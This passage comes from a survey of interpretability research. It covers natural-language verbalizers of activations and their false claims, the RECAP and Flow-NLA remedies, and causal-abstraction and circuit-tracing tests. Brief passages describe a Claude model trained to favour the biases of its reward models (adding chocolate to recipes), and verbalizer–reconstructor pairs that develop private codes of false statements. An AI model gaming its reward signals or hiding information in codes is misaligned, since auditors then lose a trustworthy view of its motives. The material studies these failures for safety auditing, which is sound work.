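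There may still be a weak preference for truth. The original beat random word swaps, which changed the wording without deliberately falsifying anything, about half the time, as expected by chance. Denamganaï had expected the fluent rivals to be harder to reject than the word swaps, but found them easier to reject.

An outside model wrote the rivals, so the reconstructor may have failed on them because their wording was unfamiliar. To check this, Denamganaï had the same model rewrite 60 texts without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1 per cent of the distance to another conversation's text, compared with 15.2 per cent for shuffling the words. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't explain much of the failure. However, one in twenty rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 25 per cent of that distance, and nobody could have identified those rewrites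 by reading them.

The 60.2 per cent may nevertheless underestimate what the reconstructor can do, because the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's text is true. When Lek and colleagues checked texts from a released NLA for the same model, on other material, their judge found that the source either contradicted or did not support 92.6 per cent of the claims. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one falsehood with another, and a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. A better test would start with claims already checked against the conversation.

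The experiment covered one checkpoint and one kind of claim, which a person could settle by reading the transcript. Denamganaï did not test a judge given only the transcript, and such a judge might well have got nearly everything right.

In another experiment, which Denamganaï recounts, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the written summaries used for the warm start. One set of summaries was normal and the other consisted of implausible claims. After full training, the two NLAs reached nearly the same fraction of variance explained, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6 per cent of claims as plausible for the NLA that started from normal summaries and only 0.7 per cent for the other.

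### What a verbalizer can say without the activation

A text could also identify an activation by restating the input that produced it, a worry researchers had already raised about earlier verbalizers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) calls information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

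The study tested two methods. Patchscopes requires no special training and inserts one activation into a model while the model processes a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage. In the main experiments, the verbalizer, which describes the activations, and the target, which produces them, were copies of the same model.

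One question in earlier benchmarks was which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues compared each method with a baseline that received the target model's input and the question as text, without any activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, neither method beat the baseline, a model given only the input. If a model can do just as well on a benchmark from the input alone, the benchmark cannot show that a verbalizer extracts anything more from an activation.

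A verbalizer doesn't have the input, so it might be reading the answer from the activation. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave the imperfect reconstruction to a language model as ordinary text. With activations from the whole passage, this method roughly matched LIT on most of the tasks. The activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to recover the question's subject and answer from its own knowledge.

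To find out which model's knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge. They trained the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite drink and other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person's name was a clue to the country, and LIT got the country right 72 per cent of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, this fell to 3 per cent, although the target had learned the shuffled facts. In a third version, the attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

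Accuracy rose once the verbalizer had also been trained on information about the invented people. On a larger set of them, Patchscopes averaged 35 per cent and LIT 24 per cent over the six attributes. But when Li and colleagues replaced the target with a model that had never been trained on information about these people, the averages were 37 and 27 per cent. That model contained nothing about them for a faithful verbalizer to report. Some of the answers were probably right by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many attempts at each question. Even so, the verbalizer's accuracy did not depend on whether the target contained the answer.

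These were not NLAs, and the models had only about 8 billion parameters. An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of its target, so the two contain much of the same information. That reduces the risk of a wrong answer but makes it harder to tell where a right one came from. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use texts from another model's NLA, with a loss in performance equal to 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the texts convey is therefore not specific to one model, as one would expect of a summary of the prompt.

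Bazzani and Mossing report a result more favorable to NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it received NLA texts from a few points in the document than when it received the document itself. By Li and colleagues' standard, this is a real gain, because prompting the model had not produced the information. But the attributes are still facts about the input, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred them far better from the document alone.

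### Flow-NLA: rewarding more than the closest guess

If the reconstruction score is a poor guide to truth, researchers could try to improve it or stop relying on it. Lek and colleagues try to improve it. They point out that the usual reward depends only on the average of the activations consistent with a text.

Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. A text says "horizontal", which rules out up and down. This is true and useful, but right and left cancel out, so their average is zero. For activations of length 1, the smallest expected error the reconstructor can achieve is

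2 − 2·‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average activation given the text z. The error is 2 with the text and 2 without it, so the verbalizer earns nothing for writing "horizontal".

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred version of the activation as well as the text:

x = a·h + b·ε

Here ε is random noise, and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor must estimate the added noise. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy version suggests only that it points right or up. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so it reduces the error and is rewarded. Training sums the errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none.

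Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. Another language model then checked each claim in the NLA's text against the source text. Using only the NLA's text, that model also tried to pick the real continuation of a passage from ten candidates.

| Target | Training | Claims the source contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 83.7% | 97.6% |
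| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 95.4% |

The texts stayed about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported. It isn't clear why the new reward should favour supported claims, since it still favours whatever helps to recover the activation, and nothing in the "horizontal" example depends on a text's claims about the source. Lek and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee that the source supports the text or that the text describes the mechanism faithfully. They add that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the results.

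### Decodability supervision: training the target instead

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audits the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, Dingeto substituted a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 2.1 per cent of the substitutions lowered the score by more than 0.05. Following the audit, Dingeto proposes changing the model under study.

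This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activations were known to contain certain topics, reconstruction detected them only 28 per cent of the time. But a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read facts directly from the activations, also had much more trouble with specific facts than with the general subject. It seems that the activations don't contain most of the details, so a verbalizer that writes several detailed paragraphs about one has to get the details from somewhere else.

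Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories made from templates, whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a detail that the target had not yet read. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded statements but still relied on the true ones. Denamganaï's rewriting test would not have found such codes because the rewrites kept every claim. However, nobody has shown that such codes exist in a full-sized NLA.

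The remedy, called RECAP, chooses some facts in advance and trains the target to keep them easy to read from its activations. A simple classifier, or *head*, tries to predict these facts from the activation, and its error becomes part of the target's own training:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w · head loss

The weight w sets how much the head matters. Dingeto tests the result with new probes to check that the target and the head have not merely adapted to each other.

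On the artificial stories, new NLAs for the retrained targets described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small real language model. There, the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. About 45 per cent of the words that the verbalizer mentioned had appeared, compared with 6 per cent for an ordinary version of the model. Any decline in the target's language modelling was too small to distinguish from zero.

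The probe was more useful than the text. It ranked a true claim from the verbalizer above a false one 96 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent without RECAP. When someone had edited the text to make its false claims score as well as possible, the probe still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 51 per cent. An auditor can use such a probe as a check that rewording the text cannot influence.

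The check works only for facts that someone chose beforehand, and RECAP gave no advantage for other words. RECAP also requires retraining the target, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the heads. Dingeto also notes that a fact can be readable in an activation without affecting the output, since replacing the activation where the facts were stored barely changed Pythia's behaviour. So a RECAP probe can confirm that the model has the information, but not that the model uses it.

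### Which claims have been tested

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that a text should meet before anyone treats it as evidence about a model:

- **Independence.** Something must be able to refute the text, and the verbalizer's training must not have had a chance to adapt to it. They suggest testing a sample of characterising claims by suppressing or steering the state in question, and giving credit in proportion to how many of the predictions come true.
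- **Reference.** The text must be about the state, not just caused by it. The activation does help to cause the text, but so do the prompt and the warm start. They would therefore publish identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports.
- **Stakes.** The more harm a mistake could do, the more checking a claim needs. A known error rate may be enough for someone who is looking for ideas, but in a safety audit a characterising claim should first pass an intervention.

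The fields would be hard to keep separate because the same words can both identify and characterise. Šekrst and Geld also want to use the share of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the share of false claims about the model's processing, though they admit that the two rates may differ.

Researchers have tested claims about the input most. Together, these claims identify the activation very well, but many are individually false, and the reconstruction score gives almost no help in finding which ones. Researchers have tested claims about what an activation stores only where they knew what to look for, as with Dingeto's chosen words. A few claims about effects, including the one about the rabbit, have passed editing tests.

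Claims about why a model gave an answer are harder to test, but Bazzani and Mossing tested them for one simple cause. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, they concluded that the square had misled the model. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's text whether the square had misled it.

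The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off. None of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA clearly raised it. They also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case training the verbalizer better would not help.

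No experiment has yet checked a claim about a model's purpose or belief, such as "the model deciding to soften bad news", against an independent record of that purpose or belief. Researchers can come close when they have trained a motive into a model, as with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that added chocolate to recipes. Šekrst and Geld point out that a deployed model suspected of hiding a motive has no such record, so the advice to confirm an NLA's text by other means is hardest to follow when people most want the tool.

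## How a component's role is tested by intervention

A person or a model has to interpret a natural-language description of a component before anyone can test it. A causal account instead predicts the result of an experiment: if researchers set this part of the network to a given value, the output will change in a given way. They then run the network and compare its output with the prediction. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and change every value inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

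### Removing a component and steering with it

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. Neuroscientists reason similarly when damage to a brain region leaves a patient unable to do something, and they assume that the region helps to do it. A component always has some value, so researchers have to choose a substitute for its normal one. Common choices are zero, the component's average over many texts, its normal value with random noise added, and its value on another text. The choice can affect the result. If a component is never at zero in normal use, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the information it carries.

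In a hypothetical network that adds three single-digit numbers, one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. If researchers ablate this group by fixing it at its average, the network will get most of its sums wrong. The same would happen if the group held only the first number, or the information that the task is addition. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

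In *steering*, researchers strengthen or weaken a direction in the model's activations and observe how the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used steering to find out when Claude Haiku 3.5 settles on a rhyme. In a couplet about a man who had to grab a carrot, the model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed both and strengthened a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This made the couplet's last word less predictable in the way they expected when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. A list of texts that activate the "rabbit" feature could not have shown where changing these features affects the rhyme.

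### Copying a value from one run into another

In an *interchange intervention*, the swap that Huang and colleagues used in their test with years, researchers record a component's value on one input, the source, and copy it into a run on another, the base. This method has two advantages over ablation. The copied value is one that the component actually takes on, and researchers can predict a specific answer, whereas with ablation they can usually predict only that performance will get worse.

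Suppose someone thinks that the adding network follows this algorithm:

S = a + b

output = S + c

For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we set S to 9 in the base run and leave c at 3, the algorithm returns 12. Suppose the hypothesis matches S with a group of neurons. Researchers record the group's activations on (4, 5, 6) and copy them into the run on (1, 2, 3). The network passes the test if it then outputs 12.

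A pass on this pair is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the source is 3 higher than the number in the same place in the base, so copying the sum of *any* two of them raises the answer by 6. The network would also give 12 if it added b and c first and the group held that sum. A source with less regular numbers, such as (4, 7, 5), separates the possibilities:

| What the group of neurons holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 5) |
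|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

All the networks in the table add correctly, so testing their answers can't tell them apart. Some well-known explanation methods have the same limitation. LIME, for example, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. Geiger and colleagues observe that it therefore gives identical explanations for two models that behave identically, however different they are inside.

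### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' theory generalises the example. It says when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, and it has three ingredients:

- an algorithm with named variables, such as a, b, c, S and the output
- an *alignment*, which assigns each variable its own part of the network and translates the values of that part into values of the variable
- a requirement that interventions on the two have matching results

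Write N for the network, A for the algorithm and τ for the translation. If i is an intervention on the network and i* is the matching intervention on the algorithm, the requirement is

τ(N after i) = A after i*

for every i that has a match. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm must have the same result as setting the corresponding neurons to a value that translates as 9.

The alignment has to specify which activations count as 9, and this doesn't require interpreting the activations themselves. The activations that occur on (4, 5, 6) count as 9 because the algorithm has S = 9 on that input. If the neurons had exactly the same activations on (1, 1, 6), where S = 2, those activations would have to count as both 9 and 2, and the claim that the neurons hold S would be false.

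An alignment leaves out neurons that correspond to no variable, merges groups of neurons into single variables, and treats many different activations as the same value. It discards this detail deliberately, because the full list of weights and operations is too detailed for anyone to understand the network from it. Geiger and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a crimson target because the target is crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Likewise, if many slightly different activations all lead the network to continue as though S were 9, the value of S explains the answer better than the exact activations do.

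The requirement is all or nothing, and trained networks seldom meet it perfectly. Researchers therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = matching swaps / tested swaps

Three single-digit inputs give 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the outputs match for 930,000 of those pairs, the accuracy is 0.93. If the neurons held b + c instead, the accuracy would be only 0.067, because a swap would match only when a and c changed by the same amount from base to source. The accuracy would also be 0.067 if the neurons had no effect on the output, because a swap would then match only when the base and the source had the same S. The failures in the table are therefore easy to detect when researchers test many pairs. But if they only copied values from a run back into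 the same run, the accuracy would be the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, and all the adding networks would score 1.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the theory on a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They set a small network's weights by hand so that it follows this algorithm. With three kinds of shape, there are 81 possible inputs. These give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, where each source supplies one intermediate result. The network and the algorithm matched on all of them.

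When they instead trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it followed the algorithm. One reason is that a trained network may spread each intermediate result over many neurons, so copying a few of them transfers fragments of several results at once. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for a rotation of the activation space that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own set of coordinates. Researchers then swap values in the rotated space and rotate back. After such a rotation, the trained network fit the algorithm.

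Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with showing in 2023 that this search also works on large language models, which made interchange interventions practical outside small, controlled settings. No one can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so the accuracy is an estimate from a sample and depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. Millière and Buckner describe work on large models as a search for approximate abstraction. An accuracy of 100 per cent would mean that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower figure measures how close the approximation is.

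### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Someone must think of an algorithm before testing it in this way. That is easy for sums and shapes, but Lindsey and colleagues expect it to be the hardest step as models become more capable. Their method instead starts by tracing what contributed to a particular output, then uses the trace to form a hypothesis.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a more readable *replacement model* and trace that instead of the original, because the original's neurons are mostly polysemantic. The main part of the replacement is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce the output of every block of neurons in the original from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features.

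Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's top prediction was the same in only half the cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement. They add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two arrive at the output in the same way.

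The trace is an attribution graph. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection between them. If s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t. The contributions arriving at t add up to the number that decides whether t is active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them at the cost of 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

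For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts that activate each feature, gave it a short label, and grouped related features by hand. In their diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The researchers settled the labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

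The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is harsher than removing them. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, while "Texas" stayed about the same. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The two paths therefore do separate jobs, as the diagram implies.

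For the swap that made the model answer "Sacramento", they took the "California" features from a second graph, made from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". An algorithm with two steps predicts the answer:

state = the state that contains the city

output = the capital of the state

If we set the state to California and leave everything else alone, the output is Sacramento. This experiment is close to an interchange intervention, but the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. A strict interchange would have copied the features' values from the Oakland run. In similar swaps, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when they represented a place other than a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism that handles the prompt.

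The test is informative because the original model produced the answer, even though the features belong to the replacement. Šekrst and Geld argue that a replacement that misrepresented the original's computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The changes in other features are weaker evidence than the answer. During an intervention, the researchers hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as the most important check.

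The two-step algorithm is only part of the computation, because the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model apparently works out the state and uses a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

Parallel routes also make it easy to overestimate a feature's role from a steering experiment. One of their models, like the model in the auditing task with the NLA, had learned to give answers favored by the systems that score them. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing its features for those systems' biases changed the answer to "vegetables". According to the graph, however, features for recipes in general, such as one for herbs, contributed more to the original answer, and training had apparently connected them directly to "chocolate". The steering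 result therefore showed that the bias features were one of the causes, but not how much they normally contribute.

### How much such an account explains

By Woodward's standard, each of these experiments supports a causal claim, but the claims reach different steps on the four-step scale. Ablation and steering reach step 3 because they let a reader predict what happens when someone changes the component. An algorithm with high interchange accuracy covers a good part of step 4, since it identifies an intermediate result, where it is in the network, what it depends on, and what depends on it. A researcher would still need another algorithm with smaller steps to show how the neurons compute S from a and b.

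The Dallas graph comes closer to step 4 because it follows particular features from the prompt to the answer, but its error nodes stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. And because the researchers take the attention patterns as given, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues' small model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to contribute almost nothing to the answer. They suspect that it mainly influenced the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

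An account can also reach step 4 for one prompt and leave step 2 largely unresolved. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. Its connection with law is irrelevant to naming the state's capital, but it may matter a great deal in another prompt. A reader could not predict from the graph alone that the feature would be active on a passage about the Texas legislature. A description written from the feature's top examples would be more useful for making that prediction.

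Lindsey and colleagues make a rough, personal estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cases they published as successes, but say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They consider the chance of missing an important computation in a safety audit very significant.

### What it costs

Training the replacement model is expensive, but researchers do it only once for each model they study. After that, the work mostly takes human attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that someone with practice can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and more time for interventions. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours of work for each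 prompt understood, not counting interventions.

Part of this work is becoming easier. Neuronpedia reports that researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents circuit-tracer, a free program that draws the graphs for any model that already has trained transcoders. Users can also set features to any value and observe the effect on the output. Patel and colleagues' system automates the labelling and grouping.

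In interchange tests, by contrast, the human work comes before the test is run, when someone has to propose the algorithm and decide which inputs would distinguish it from rival algorithms. For the adding network, a computer could then record the neurons' activations on all 1,000 inputs and run all million swaps without anyone reading the results.

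## Whether causal accounts avoid the problem

When researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Sacramento", and this result did not depend on reading any description. A description's score depends on how a simulator reads it, whereas an interchange test only requires a computer to compare outputs.

This is close to what Fodor wanted from a language that a machine executes. The test compares the network with what the program does when it runs, and the program returns one value of S for each input. A sceptic can ask whether the plus sign in "S = a + b" means addition or quus, but that dispute would not change any result. The program also predicts results for inputs that nobody has tried, so it is more than a record of past experiments.

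The regress therefore does not arise in the comparison itself. It could still arise when someone describes in words what the experiments have established. The experiments could also be consistent with several incompatible accounts.

### Nine or minus nine

The network that adds three digits passed its tests with the algorithm S = a + b, output = S + c. It would also have passed with this one:

T = −(a + b)

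output = c − T

In the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the activations that counted as 9 now count as −9, and the algorithm still returns 3 − (−9) = 12. Both algorithms give the same result on all million swaps, so no interchange test can show whether the neurons hold the sum or its negative.

S has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18. Any 19 different labels for them will do, with or without minus signs, and even colours would work, as long as the last step translates them back. Just reshuffling the original numbers gives 19!, or about 10¹⁷, algorithms that all pass.

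Most of these differences are harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The tests show that the neurons are in a different state for each total of a and b, and that the network adds c to that total. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that playing such a role can be enough to give an internal state its content, provided that the inputs and outputs already have theirs. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If something in the child's brain depends on whether the faces have the same expression, and affects the answer accordingly, it represents whether the expressions match. By this reasoning, "9" and "−9" are two notations for the state that a 4 and a 5 produce.

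A name like "Texas" usually claims more than a role. The Dallas experiment fits an algorithm that goes from the city to the state and from the state to its capital. It fits this algorithm equally well:

V = the capital of the state that contains the city

output = V

Each state has one capital, so replacing Texas with California in the first algorithm has the same effect as replacing Austin with Sacramento in the second. If the same features also helped to answer a question about the state's largest city, the second algorithm would need a clumsy extra step ("the largest city in the state whose capital is V"), but it would still pass the swap test. The researchers chose the label "Texas" based on the texts that activate the features, so the label also implies something about when the features are active, which the swap did not test.

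Names also imply a standard of correctness. Suppose the network adds correctly except that its neurons represent 7 + 8 as 16. The algorithm with S = a + b matches the network on 99 per cent of swaps, while an algorithm that includes the mistake matches on all of them. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, such a network implements the algorithm with the mistake. Calling the 16 an error requires preferring the less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler or because something tends to correct the network towards it. The swap results do not justify that preference. The same choice arose over whether the day-names neuron's activity on "May" was a mistake.

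### Sums too large to test

Researchers can try every swap on a network that adds single digits, but not on one that adds numbers of up to 20 digits. Suppose the larger network adds correctly unless its first two numbers total more than a billion, in which case it uses 5 as their total. If researchers test only numbers below a thousand, the algorithm S = a + b and the quus-like algorithm that correctly describes the network both pass every test.

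Random sampling gives only a limited guarantee. If 10,000 random swaps all match, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of swaps *drawn in the same way* would fail. They learn nothing about numbers larger than any in the sample. Real models can behave differently on such numbers. Barman and colleagues' language models, for example, added well only at the lengths they had trained on.

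Someone with a causal account can at least investigate further. Researchers might discover that the network has nowhere to store a tenth digit, and so predict that it will fail on long sums without trying one. But they would have to test that discovery too, on a limited number of inputs, unless the network was small enough to analyse completely from its weights.

Geiger and colleagues note another risk, that a method for learning where a variable is located, such as distributed alignment search, will find one that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search.

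### Many accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation when a network is small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking whether only the first or only the second is true.

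They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran each part of the network that connects inputs to output on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every assignment of logic gates to each circuit's neurons that fit the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an interchange accuracy of 1. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 different mappings in total.

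One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have an activation of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are true. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "true", and AND if only 2 does.

The counts exclude relabellings like −9, because Méloux and colleagues ignored interpretations that only swapped true and false. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers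 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Running a circuit on its own shows that it *could* compute XOR, but not that the whole network relies on it. A network with spare neurons may contain many circuits that could compute XOR, and interventions on the complete network might rule some of them out. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed interchange tests. A shortage of inputs doesn't explain the disagreement either, since XOR has only four apart from noise.

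Nobody has done a search like this on a language model, where it would be infeasible. The problem may be less severe in language models, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models has to show why.

### Maps that do the calculation themselves

Distributed alignment search rotates the activation space before swapping values, but the theory of causal abstraction also permits more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if researchers may use any reversible map at all. They assume that:

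- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is an endless one
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network gives the right answers to the task.

Given these assumptions, *every* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network.

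Roughly, this is because an activation that occurs on only one input identifies that input. From the activation for (4, 7, 5), a complicated enough map can compute a + b, b + c or any other value an algorithm requires. After the swap, the map has to convert the result into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the assumptions guarantee that such an activation exists. With maps this flexible, the input (4, 7, 5) would no longer separate a network that adds a and b first from one that adds b and c first. Both algorithms would pass on both networks, because the map would do the calculation that the algorithm attributes to the network.

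The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to predict that Kristi gave it to "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With the most complex maps, they reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random parameters. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, including before the first step.

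An untrained model can't complete the sentence, so these scores must come from the map. Geiger and colleagues write that the required maps were so complex that even flexible networks could not learn them. That claim fits the results for one algorithm on a simpler task, where accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, but it doesn't fit the results on Pythia.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

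Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about whether the mind is a kind of computer program. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states according to rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. We can therefore label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the machine's sequence, ABABABA.

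In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels fit only what happened on one occasion. An object implements a machine only if it *would* also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. The labels therefore only restate the record. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open physical system implements the *trace* of a program, meaning the states the program passes through on one run. Even if he is right, a trace is of little use to researchers who want to know what a network would do if they changed it.

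But Chalmers himself shows that requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances is not enough. An object that keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it implements every automaton that would give the same outputs as the object. For example, a device that always prints 0, if given such a record and dial, implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way, because a mapping can derive the prime-checker's state from the record. In a network that satisfies Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, the activations serve as such a record.

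Chalmers's solution is to require that the object's state have several components, each in its own physical region, and that the components affect one another as the automaton specifies. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if every component recorded the previous state of all the others, but an object with three components would have to grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps.

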